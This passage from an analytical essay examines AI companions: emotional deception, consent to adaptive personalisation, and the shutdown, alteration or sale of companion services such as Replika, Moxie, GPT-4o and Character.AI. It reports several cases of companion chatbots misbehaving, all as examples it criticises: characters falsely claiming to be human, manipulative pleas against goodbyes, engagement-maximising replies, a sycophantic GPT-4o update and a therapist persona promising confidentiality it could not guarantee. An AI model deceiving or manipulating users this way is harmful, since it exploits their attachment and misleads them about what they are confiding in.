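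It is harder to say whether a robot deceives young children, because they pretend so much. A child who feeds a teddy bear usually knows that it isn't hungry. A robot that asks for food and remembers who fed it acts out what she would otherwise imagine, so she may find it harder to tell what is pretend. Sharkey and Sharkey cite a study in which toddlers bonded with a robot at their day-care centre over five months. As indirect evidence of what robot care could do to babies, they also point to Romanian orphanages and to baby monkeys raised with wire or cloth "mothers". Those are cases of extreme deprivation, so they are poor evidence of what happens when a child plays with a robot for an hour. A more ordinary risk is that she will tell the robot her secrets, which a connected toy may send to a company.

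Other users know what a chatbot is and become attached anyway. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes people who were deeply attached to chatbots while denying that they had sentience or rights. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) discusses users who know that a chatbot is programmed but still attribute intentions to it. Harvard's D3 Institute reports a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member.

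"Deception" is often the wrong word for what happens to users who have few false beliefs about what their companion is. De Freitas and colleagues tested replies to a user's goodbye, and one of them, "Please don't leave, I need you!", could appeal to the user's sympathy without changing his beliefs. That makes it closer to manipulation than to a lie, and knowing the facts does little to protect him from it.

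### Pepper and the Seven Wonders

Little of this debate is based on observation. In the field study *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) tested whether a robot's displays of emotion deceived older adults or made them attached to it. Fourteen people aged 61 to 90, from two retirement villages, completed the study. Pepper, a humanoid robot, taught them about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds in eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks. In its emotional mode, Pepper changed its pitch, speed and gestures to seem happy or sad. Ten people met both the emotional and the neutral Pepper, and a control group of four met only the neutral one.

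The ten responded about equally to the two versions on every measure of acceptance and perception. They saw the robot as more of a social being than the control group did (p = .046), but this could easily be chance, because the researchers compared the groups on many measures and one group had only four people. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow. Two people, who had both met the emotional version, were already highly attached when the researchers first measured attachment, after four sessions, and they stayed that way.

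Afterwards, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the 14 participants thought it had, and all three found this acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others saw no deception because they thought of Pepper as a machine or a tool.

This question can't identify the people Sparrow worries about, because people who are deceived don't know it. The three who answered yes had noticed the pretence. They included the only two people who were highly attached, which weakly suggests that recognising a display of feeling as pretence doesn't prevent a bond.

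The study offers only limited reassurance about companions, because thirteen of the participants had a partner and said they weren't lonely, and van Maris and colleagues deliberately kept deception low. Their robot sounded pleased about the Statue of Zeus, which is much less deceptive than telling users it missed them.

### What personalisation adds

Pepper's emotional mode was the same for everyone, whereas Bell's character came from Joseph's reactions. This difference makes it harder, in three ways, to rebut the charge of deception.

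Bell's backstory is the clearest case of deception. Bell was given a childhood beside a harbour because Joseph talked longest about boats, and nobody told him that this was the reason. Novelists also invent childhoods, but they give every reader the same one, and the cover says that the book is a novel. Danaher's defence of superficial signals does not cover Bell's story, because he accepts that a signal is deceptive if it conflicts with other evidence, and Bell came from a factory and had a different past in January. If Joseph believes the story instead of treating it as a game, he is mistaken about what makes him feel close to Bell.

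Tuning affection to one person also makes the evidence he would use to judge it less reliable. Danaher tells users to look for consistent behaviour, but software that learns which expressions of concern Joseph responds to will drop the ones that seem insincere to him. By December, Bell may seem more sincere than it did in January only because it has learned what he finds sincere. A charming person can do something similar, but people can also judge a friend by what the friend gives up for them. Joseph can't judge Bell that way because it gives up nothing.

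A commercial purpose doesn't by itself make concern false, since a salaried nurse can care a great deal about her patients. But when a patient's interests conflict with income, a good nurse still puts the patient first. If Bell were trained with Chai's rule, which marks down any reply that ends a conversation, it would tend to keep a user talking even when stopping would be better for the user, despite its apparent concern.

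Joseph can't observe this, because he hears only the reply, not the reason the software chose it. This fits Danaher's third kind of deception, with the operator as Cyrano. The operator might answer that it concealed nothing, because its terms of service mention personalisation. That answer would be stronger if Joseph had read and understood the terms. Whether he could then agree to such an arrangement is a question about consent.

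### Telling users that it is a machine

The obvious remedy is to tell people the truth, and lawmakers have begun to require it. At the least, a companion should give an honest answer to someone who asks whether it is human. Andelka Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, put this question to characters on several services in November 2026. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes the answers:

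| Service | What the character answered |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, a time traveller | Yes, it was human |
| Character.AI, Oscar Wilde | "I am quite human, I assure you" |
| Kindroid, a time traveller | Mostly human, and born human |
| Nomi | It thought it was human, but later said it could not say whether it was an AI |
| Nastia, first character | Not quite human |
| Nastia, second character | Human, and "fully flesh and blood" |
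| Pi | Not human, but an AI |

A handful of screenshots can't show how common such answers are, and some of the answers are worse than others. Hardly anyone will think they are chatting with the real Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900, and the Wilde character answers in role, as an actor would. The second Nastia character is more troubling because nothing in the quoted exchange indicates that it is part of a story. The character said it was giving a straight answer, then asked the user what had prompted the doubt.

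These answers also weaken the fiction defence. An audience can enjoy a fire on stage because the actors would stop the play if the theatre were burning. Similarly, users can play along safely only if they get a serious answer when they ask a serious question, and a companion that stays in character whatever they ask never gives them one. A companion playing a time traveller could stay in character for most questions and still break character for this one.

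Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health communication and media, argue in a 2026 commentary that regular reminders may not work for people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. In Newswav's *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI*, Laestadius says that current evidence does not support the idea that remembering it's a chatbot keeps people from getting attached. Campos-Castillo explains in the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. A reminder might then encourage them to reveal more. The two researchers note that these disclosures lack the protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026).

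They also fear that reminders will hurt people who get comfort from a companion and are already sad that it isn't human. They warn that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

The commentary makes a good case that reminders could fail, but as an opinion piece it doesn't establish that they do more harm than good. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. A useful trial would randomly assign companion users to reminders of different wording and frequency, or to no reminders, and track their attachment, distress and time with other people for several months.

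It should also test a different message. Joseph has always known that Bell is a machine, so reminding him every three hours would teach him nothing. He doesn't know that Bell's software favours whatever keeps him talking, or that the harbour came from his own stories about the ferries.

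## What users can consent to when the system keeps changing

Suppose the operator told Joseph all of this and he agreed to let Bell carry on. Adults are free to accept many kinds of influence, and his agreement would answer much of the charge of deception. But in January he could agree only to the companion he had then, and by December it has adapted into a different one.

### The conditions of informed consent

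Medicine has the most developed account of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* defines consent as permission for someone to do something to you "under a certain description". It counts only if you have the capacity to decide, have received and understood the relevant information, and choose voluntarily. You can change your mind, even after agreeing several times. Doctors need this kind of consent for substantial intrusions on a patient's body or private sphere, but not for trivial ones, such as looking at a mole on the patient's cheek from across the desk.

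By this standard, Bell can speak louder to be heard over the kettle without asking, but keeping a lasting record of a widower's grief or reshaping a companion's character around that grief is a substantial intrusion.

The requirement for information is hard to meet. The operator can tell Joseph that Bell's software favours long conversations, but it can't warn him in January about the harbour childhood, because nobody knows about it yet. He can agree only to something like "Bell will adapt to you", which covers both dropping the puns and leaving the quarrel out of his memories of Ruth. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) recommends telling users of romantic companions about the AI's limitations, including its lack of consciousness and felt desire, but that information doesn't cover how the companion will change.

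Understanding is a separate condition, because people can receive information without taking it in. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out an entire organ. The word "personalisation" can mislead in the same way. Still, Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person doesn't understand everything that ought to be disclosed. This seems right, since otherwise hardly anyone could consent to anything. Joseph can consent without knowing how a reward model works, as long as he understands any fact that would change his answer.

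Joseph, like most adult users, has the capacity to decide, but capacity is less steady than the law tends to assume. Berzuk and colleagues cite an argument by Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo that vulnerability shifts with circumstances and that a product's design can create it. Someone who could weigh a privacy setting sensibly at noon may agree to anything at three in the morning if they have only the companion to talk to.

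European data protection law gives the most concrete tests of whether consent is voluntary and can be withdrawn. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains them in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Consent isn't free if refusing or withdrawing it brings a penalty, and the law presumes it isn't free if the company makes it a non-negotiable part of the terms. The guidelines give the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless users share their location for advertising. Bell's operator could reply that personalisation is part of the service Joseph's daughter pays for. That may justify learning when he takes his pills, but Bell doesn't need an accent from his home coast to remind him to take them.

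### Whether knowing is enough

Berzuk and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers in Manitoba, doubt that even perfect information would make consent meaningful. Consent assumes that people can use what they know when they decide. Social robots rely on responses that start in infancy and may be partly biological. Babies follow a robot's gaze, and adults see emotion in a moving stick. If these responses persist in people who know that the robot is a machine, telling them so doesn't restore their control.

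In one experiment, people did menial tasks knowing they could quit at any time. Whenever someone tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed, although many thought the robot was broken or mistaken. In other experiments, people poured orange juice over a plant because a robot told them to, or followed a robot the wrong way in a staged evacuation.

These results show that knowledge often fails to protect people, but not that it never can. More than half of the participants in the first experiment stopped, and those who carried on may have been deferring to the researchers behind the robot. People who followed a robot in an evacuation may have believed that it would lead them out, and better information could correct that belief.

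One objection is that advertisements, films and charming people also affect us in ways that knowledge doesn't prevent, yet we don't usually conclude that nobody can consent to them. Berzuk and colleagues themselves point out that viewers form bonds with film characters they know to be fictional. A man who buys a ticket to a sad film expects to cry and may be paying for that experience. His consent is valid if he knows enough to decide whether to go, even if that knowledge doesn't stop him from crying.

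Berzuk and colleagues reply that robots combine several kinds of influence. A salesperson adjusts the pitch to what he notices about a customer, but a sales robot could also read tiny facial movements and search the customer's social media, with no outward sign. Its physical body adds to the pressure. The point about data is a good one, but it also applies to targeted advertising online, so it doesn't make robots a special case.

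A better reply is that Bell, unlike a film character, might ask the user for further consent, such as access to a bedroom camera. Agreeing to be moved by a companion doesn't make it fair for the operator to use those feelings to get further agreement. The operator can avoid this by asking in a letter or on a plain screen, and by keeping Bell from commenting on the request.

Berzuk and colleagues also compare operators to bars. Canadian courts require a bar to take steps to keep its customers safe, even though they choose every drink, because the bar profits from their drinking and alcohol weakens their judgement. An operator that profits from attachment could owe its users similar care, whatever they have agreed to. The EDPB also limits what consent can justify, holding that it doesn't make it lawful for a company to collect data it doesn't need for its stated purpose.

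Berzuk and colleagues propose two goals for designers. The first is to narrow the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do. They accept that every social robot creates some gap, and suggest confining it to matters that wouldn't affect the user's decision. That would allow a cheerful voice but rule out a hidden camera. The second goal is to protect people's ability to decide for themselves, especially about whether to interact with the robot at all. Both goals are sensible, but Berzuk and colleagues don't specify how small the gap should be or how much protection is enough.

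### Agreeing in January to the companion of December

Attachment can form quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions were given a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the way they saw it had moved significantly closer to the way they saw their own companions. People new to AI companions might take longer, but these results suggest that a relationship can be well under way before a monthly subscription first renews.

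Attachment matters because it makes refusing harder. Suppose Joseph would dislike the harbour story by 5 units, and the only way to refuse it is to give Bell up. In January, he would dislike losing Bell by 2 units, so he would refuse. In December, he would dislike losing Bell by 9 units, so he would accept the story even though he dislikes it just as much. His agreement in December would be better evidence of his attachment than of his opinion of the story.

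Much of this problem comes from the all-or-nothing choice. If Joseph could turn down the harbour story and keep everything else about Bell, he would lose little by refusing in either month, and his answer would depend on what he thought of the story. Separate choices would remove the part of the problem that the operator created, but not all of it, because by December Bell may also have changed his taste in stories.

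An operator could ask for consent in three ways.

| Form of consent | What Joseph does | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | Accepts the terms in January | He decides before he is attached | He can't foresee the changes |
| Renewed | Reviews the changes every few months | He judges changes that have happened | He is attached by then, and may tire of being asked |
| Consent to limits | Chooses in January what may change and what may not | His early judgement governs later changes | He may overlook something, or his wishes may change |

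One-off consent is the most common kind and the least suitable for a companion that keeps changing. According to the National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows*, under the EDPB's guidelines companies must refresh consent at "appropriate intervals", which depend on the context and on what people expect. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it and must not lead to a worse service. The last requirement is hard to meet with companions. If Joseph withdraws his consent to the user model, Bell will forget him, and he'll feel this as a loss even if the operator adds no penalty.

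Consent to limits is the best foundation because Joseph sets them before Bell can influence his judgement. He might let Bell change its jokes and pace freely, require it to ask before changing its accent or backstory, and forbid it to alter his stories about Ruth. He can then renew his consent later to address changes he didn't foresee. The first renewal should come within a few weeks, show him the January version of Bell beside the current one, and let him switch back. If he ignores the renewal request, Bell should stay as it is.

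The user must also be able to change the limits, or the ones he chose in January would still bind him in December. A tighter limit could take effect at once and a looser one after a week, and the companion should never suggest loosening one. This is untested, and some users would find it a nuisance, but it would need their attention only when something important is about to change.

### Consent to what the system infers

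People usually agree to sensors, such as a microphone or a camera. Andriella and colleagues observe that users may not know what the system will infer from the recordings, or how it will combine them. Joseph may be content for Bell to hear him without knowing that it could estimate his mood from his voice, or work out that he talks longest when he is sad. Researchers sometimes hide such inferences from participants to avoid influencing their behaviour. Andriella and colleagues think this gap in users' knowledge may be wider with commercial products, which lack the ethical oversight that studies have.

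Audits of ChatGPT's memory show that users seldom start this process themselves. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 stored memories from 80 users. Only 4% followed a user's request to remember or forget something. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details unless the user asks, but 35% of the participants had health information in memory. A language model sorted the entries, so these shares are approximate.

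Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over 95% of entries were made without an explicit request. The system also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits. For example, a user who mentioned a bad week of sleep could be recorded as having insomnia.

Both audits detected requests by looking for phrases such as "remember this" in the user's message. So they show that users seldom asked ChatGPT to store something, which doesn't mean users objected when it did. OpenAI discloses that ChatGPT may save useful details unprompted, and users can review and delete them. But few people are likely to check a list they don't know is growing, and users confide more in a companion than in a general-purpose chatbot.

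Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had told ChatGPT, but users may not have agreed to have even accurate memories stored, especially if they confided in what felt like a friend. Andriella and colleagues want robots to signal when they are recording, to show what they collect and infer, and to let people adjust both for different situations. Joseph could then find the entry "avoids talking about the quarrel" and dispute or delete it, though he might not enjoy reading it.

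Consent to share information with one agent may not extend to another. In *Migratable AI*, Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues (2020) had 72 people act out a trip to a job interview. At a mock home, each told an Alexa speaker their name and how they felt about the interview. They then met a receptionist robot and a talking screen in a waiting room. These two machines kept the first agent's face and voice for some participants but not others. They also either had the information the person had given Alexa or had to ask for it again.

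Some participants disliked it when an apparently different agent knew what they had said. One reported that after meeting the receptionist, "I no longer trusted Alexa". Bransky and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people regard such sharing without consent as a violation of privacy and trust. However, average trust was higher when the machines shared information, at 0.67 against 0.61 on a scale up to 1. Most of that difference probably comes from the group in which the face and voice moved along with the information, which trusted the agents significantly more than each of the other three groups did. Each group had only 18 people.

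The participants seem to have judged the sharing by whether they were still dealing with the same character. That is a poor guide to who has the information, because the same system stored it whichever character appeared on the screen. An operator could make transferring data feel acceptable just by keeping Bell's voice. Requests for consent should therefore name the company and the purpose. The setting also matters. Bransky and colleagues describe research suggesting that people might welcome being remembered in healthcare but find it intrusive in a department store.

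### Deciding for children and people with dementia

Some users can't give valid consent. Berzuk and colleagues repeatedly discuss the autistic boy who met NAO, the small humanoid robot. He would probably not understand that a robot can record his secrets and pass them on. The robot's influence on him is also deliberate, since the purpose of the session is to change his behaviour.

His parents would have to decide for him, often under a take-it-or-leave-it contract. If they believe he needs the robot, they may accept terms that free the company from blame, and courts rarely interfere with a bad bargain. Berzuk and colleagues conclude that informed consent in such a case may be "merely a convenient legal fiction". That goes too far, since parents validly consent to operations they only partly understand, but they can rely on a surgeon who has a duty to the child. Here they could rely on a therapist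 with no stake in the robot, who could approve each change before the robot makes it. This would also help because, as Andriella and colleagues warn, unpredictable behaviour can distress autistic children.

For adults who have lost capacity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two substitutes for consent: instructions the person left in advance, and a proxy. In medical ethics, a proxy should usually choose what the person would have chosen or, if nobody can tell, what is best for them. Young children have no earlier adult views to consult, so parents have to go by the children's interests and give more weight to the children's wishes as they grow up.

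In dementia, a person's present contentment can conflict with their earlier views. A retired engineer who always despised gadgets may now be happiest with Paro, the robotic seal, on his lap. His present contentment should probably take priority, since a short session with a seal does him little harm. His earlier views deserve more weight if the robot would record private things he tells it or speak in his late wife's voice. People could leave instructions about artificial companions while they are well, as some already do about medical treatment.

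A person needs less capacity to refuse than to consent. According to the encyclopedia, someone's refusal of an intervention in their body often counts even if they couldn't validly consent to it. The same should hold for a companion. If a resident pushes Paro away or a child turns his back on NAO, the session should end, even if a proxy has consented.

Proxies, like buyers, have their own interests, but involving several people who know the user makes it less likely that the decision will rest on one person's convenience. The operator might offer its user model as a guide to what the person would want. The model may hold more detail than any relative remembers, but the operator has a financial stake in the answer, and the companion has helped shape the preferences on record.

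### Visitors and other people in the record

Joseph's daughter has never agreed to anything as a user, but Bell hears her whenever she visits. Andriella and colleagues note that a mobile robot is harder for bystanders to avoid than a fixed device, because they can't tell where its sensors will be next. A robot can also start a conversation and draw out information that a passive microphone would not pick up. It can reveal private information about the user too, for instance if it reminds him about his tablets in front of guests.

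A notice by the front door would inform visitors but give them little choice, since a daughter who objects to the recording can hardly be expected to stop seeing her father. It would be better for the robot, by default, to show clearly when it is recording, build user models only of people who have agreed to it, and discard what it hears from guests. Joseph should also be able to switch off its microphone without losing its other features. Andriella and colleagues treat bystanders' right to delete their data as an open question. It is a hard one because a company may have to identify a visitor's voice before it can delete that visitor's data.

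Even if Bell ignored every guest, it would learn about them from Joseph, who talks to it about his daughter's divorce and his friends' debts. Nobody needs permission to discuss such things with a friend, but a friend forgets most of what he hears, while an operator can search the record years later or try to sell it. The people Joseph mentions can't consent to this, and he can't consent for them. The operator can still protect them by letting Bell use such details in the conversation but keeping the details out of the user model.

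## What happens when a companion is altered, sold or shut down

Joseph owns the robot on his kitchen table, but Bell's voice, jokes and memories of Ruth come from the operator's computers. The operator can replace the software, sell the business or turn off the servers, and Joseph can't prevent any of it. He could suddenly lose Bell even if the robot's motors still worked.

### What makes it the same companion

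Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. The word "the" is a type, and each "the" printed in a book is a token. Arnold and Scheutz apply this distinction to robots in *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity* (HRI stands for human-robot interaction). A new robot is one of many interchangeable tokens, like a new car of a given model. It becomes a particular robot through what happens to it, such as a dent, a sticker or the things its owner tells it.

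Arnold and Scheutz cite owners of Roomba vacuum cleaners, and soldiers who had defused bombs with remote-controlled PackBots, who wanted their own damaged machine back rather than an identical copy. A scratch on the original shows that it was there when something happened. But they also mention research on Aibo and Roomba that suggests otherwise, and people throw away many old phones without mourning them.

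A chatbot companion on Replika is distinguished by its persona and its memories of one user, rather than by physical marks such as scratches, but it runs on a model that it shares with other people's companions. When the operator updates that model, all of those companions change overnight.

Memory alone can't settle the question of identity. Suppose the operator copied Bell's user model into a second robot and sent that robot to Joseph's daughter. Both robots could retell the week at the lake, but only one was in the kitchen when Joseph first described it, and he would probably call that one the real Bell. If a power surge then destroyed the original, he might well accept the copy as Bell. This reaction fits the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that a later thing counts as the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one closely enough and nothing else continues it better.

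Bell changed more between January and December than it would have in many updates, yet Joseph never felt that he had lost it. An update can feel like a death because it is sudden and has nothing to do with the user. That sense of loss is a poor guide to whether the operator has behaved well, because Joseph did not agree to the gradual changes either.

Arnold and Scheutz ask which features of a robot people rely on and what happens when those features disappear, without trying to settle what a robot really is. In four recent cases, users stood to lose quite different things.

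| Case | What changed or may change | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | How the companion responded to intimacy | Its name, appearance and shared history |
| Moxie, 2024 | Everything that depended on the company's servers | The robot's body |
| GPT-4o, 2025 and 2026 | The model, and so the manner of its replies | The user's account and past chats |
| Character.AI, 2026 | The company that holds the conversations | The characters and most chat histories, if the sale goes through |

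### Replika without erotic role-play

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app without warning users, and companions that had flirted for years began to change the subject. In late March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before 1 February. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the aim was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

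*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users who felt the update had changed their companion's identity mourned it more and valued the new version less. Experiments supported this link. Users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of various other products. However, people can misjudge how they would feel about an imagined loss, and the most upset users are the most likely to post about a real one. The research is therefore better evidence of why some users grieved than of how many did.

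The same update could end a relationship for one user and go unnoticed by another. Someone who used Replika to practise conversation still had the companion he knew. But for a user who thought of her Replika as a husband, its affection was a large part of what made it the companion she knew. Losing that affection may have been harder to bear because the name and face stayed the same.

Luka had a plausible safety reason to act, because an app without reliable age checks shouldn't offer erotic conversation to anyone who opens it. But Luka had advertised and sold this intimacy, and it restored the feature based on when users had joined, which doesn't indicate their age or vulnerability. That looks more like meeting an obligation to existing customers than judging who could use the feature safely.

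### Moxie and the closure of Embodied

Moxie was a small $799 talking robot that helped children of about five to ten practise social skills. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie relied on remote servers for conversation, so it would stop working when the company could no longer pay for them. Embodied offered no general refund, but it gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children.

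Nobody had decided that Moxie was unsafe or that the children no longer needed it. When the robot has stopped talking, it may be hard to explain to a six-year-old who considered it a friend that nothing the child did caused the closure.

Members of the former technical team then developed OpenMoxie, software that let a family run the robot from their own computer. The family had to install an update while the company's servers were still working, and a parent needed some technical skill. OpenMoxie made it possible for some households to keep using the robot after its operator shut down. However, unless somebody also saves the child's history with the robot, a revived Moxie may seem to the child like a friend who has forgotten them.

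### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI never marketed GPT-4o as a companion, but many ChatGPT users had grown attached to its warm manner. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 to replace its older models and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired GPT-4o.

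On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to give newer models more warmth and more personality settings. It did not present the retirement as a safety measure, although the sycophantic update it had reversed in April 2025 was a version of GPT-4o.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users as early as April 2025, so a tenth of a percent of them could easily be hundreds of thousands of people. The people who still sought out an old model were also likely to be those who cared most about it. Although low use is a good reason for a company to stop maintaining a product, it is a poor measure of how much the remaining users will lose.

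ChatGPT's users experienced almost the reverse of what Moxie's owners did. They kept their records, and a new model could draw on them, but it answered differently. Two weeks' notice gave people time to save favourite conversations and say goodbye, though it was arguably short for someone who had talked to the model every night for a year.

### Character.AI goes up for sale

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep trading under court supervision while it deals with its debts, often by selling what it owns. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the app had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, but the company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

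Character.AI split the sale in two. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology, which left the app, the brand and the user base for another buyer. On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for these, at $10 million. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder had existed for one day. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer confidential. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the backer be named, and that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

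The auction took place on 1 December. The next day the company named both winners in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million, and Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". Some press reports gave the price of the platform as $24.7 million. Both figures describe the same bid, as The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) makes clear. The smaller figure counts only the cash, so the rest must be worth at least

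*$32 million − $24.7 million = $7.3 million*

The company did not break down the non-cash part. It may include debts the buyer takes over, since the opening bid did. Disney's $20 million is separate from both figures.

As of 5 December 2026, neither sale was final. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both around the end of the month. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs fails, another bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform instead.

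### What the states want for the conversations

Users had reason to think their chats were private. A Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist told consumer groups that tested it, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The company's privacy policy made no such promise. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous", while the company argued that it already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

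Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, describes four of them:

- The buyer must have effective age checks.
- It must remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers.
- It must not train models on chats beyond what users agreed to.
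- A user's refusal of advertising must apply to the whole account, not just one device.

Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the template contract Character.AI offered bidders in early November contained none of the attorneys general's nine conditions. Smirks and Pangs signed a fuller version on 16 November. That version required a court order letting the chats transfer without users' further consent and protecting the buyer from liability for earlier conversations, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI's promises in it about privacy and age checks would lapse once the sale closed. The parties signed this version before the auction, so the final terms may differ.

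The states won an independent review. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman and that the Justice Department's trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist. She advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy, but the judge decides.

By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general. They asked the court to reject the proposed terms, or at least to keep children's chats and other sensitive information out of any sale. Hong reports that 2.1 million of the 21 million US accounts belonged to registered minors. The records for sale also included location data and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

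When Character.AI announced the winners, it replied that this was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs would run the platform, and the chats would move with it so that people could continue their conversations. Accounts belonging to users under 18 would not transfer.

This meets much of the states' minimum request, but it depends on how well the company knows its users' ages. The states had warned in October that the company might have filed some children's data as adult data, and if a child gave a false birthday, their data would presumably go to the new owner with the adults' data. The new owner would also receive the adults' own confessions. Many of the protections for children are also voluntary, so a new owner could drop them. The Illinois Attorney General raises this concern in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

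Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a legal right to the data used to build its models. The concern is sound, because deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. But a pause would be expensive. The winning bid's cash would cover only about three months of the company's recent losses. If the money ran out, users would lose their companions, and someone would still have to look after the records.

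### Notice and a gradual ending

These cases suggest that an operator owes its users some warning. A warning lets people save what matters to them, make other arrangements and say goodbye. Luka gave its users no warning in 2023, and OpenAI gave none before it first withdrew GPT-4o.

An operator sometimes has to make a change without notice. When OpenAI found that its April 2025 update was encouraging impulsive behaviour, giving a month's notice before reversing it would have meant another month of bad advice. But OpenAI could explain the reversal on the day it made it. If Luka had explained its own change the same day, its users would still have lost something, but they would not have had to work out what had happened from a companion's sudden coldness.

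A company that is looking for money can hardly announce that it may shut down, because customers and investors would leave and make failure more likely. Moxie's maker could still have told families before they bought the robot that it would stop working without its servers, and what the company would do if that happened. Companies can give this kind of notice while they are financially healthy.

Arnold and Scheutz suggest warning people that their reaction to losing a robot may be much stronger than they expect. They also want designers to prepare for a person to take over from the robot. If Bell had a month left, its operator could tell Joseph and his daughter in a plain message. Bell should not use the month to sell Joseph an extension, but it could spend some of that time helping him arrange lifts to his card game.

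Nobody has shown that users suffer less when they have a long time to say goodbye. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, users' sadness rose mostly as the end approached. An operator could let each user choose an earlier end date, and carers might choose one for a person with dementia who would otherwise hear the bad news as if for the first time every morning.

Keeping the servers on for a few months costs money just when a failing company has least. The operator can set it aside beforehand. Suppose it has sold 10,000 robots and each costs $3 a month to run. Three months of service would cost

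*10,000 × $3 × 3 = $90,000*

or $9 per robot, about 1% of Moxie's price. (The running cost is invented, and a heavily used companion could cost far more.) The money would have to sit in a separate account that creditors couldn't claim. No company should have to run a companion at a loss for ever, but one that sells a child a friend can reasonably pay for an orderly ending in advance.

### Who keeps the memories

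Arnold and Scheutz recommend passing important information and history to a robot's successor, as far as this meets users' needs. For Joseph, that would mean a copy of his conversations and of Bell's user model in a format another product could read. Having this copy would also make it easier for him to leave while Bell was still running, which gives an operator a commercial reason to refuse.

An export does not preserve everything users value in a companion. GPT-4o's users kept their chats but still missed its manner, which came from a model that OpenAI did not give them. The file would also include things Joseph had said about his daughter's divorce, so he should be able to remove parts of it before giving it to another company. He might also prefer to leave out Bell's version of the lake.

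When a companion shuts down, the safest default is to delete its data after users have had time to take a copy. The operator may need to keep some records for lawsuits, as Character.AI might, but it can restrict access to them and not offer them to a buyer.

If the companion continues under a new owner, deleting all the chats would destroy what many users want to keep. Character.AI's argument for moving the chats with the platform is strongest here, but it justifies moving only the chats of people who come back. The new owner could ask each user for permission the next time they sign in, and the old records could stay sealed until then. Whoever held the sealed records would delete any that were still unclaimed after, say, a year. A buyer that means to run the service would lose little, since it can't continue a conversation with someone who never returns. A buyer that insists on having those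 people's records anyway probably wants them for some purpose other than running the service.

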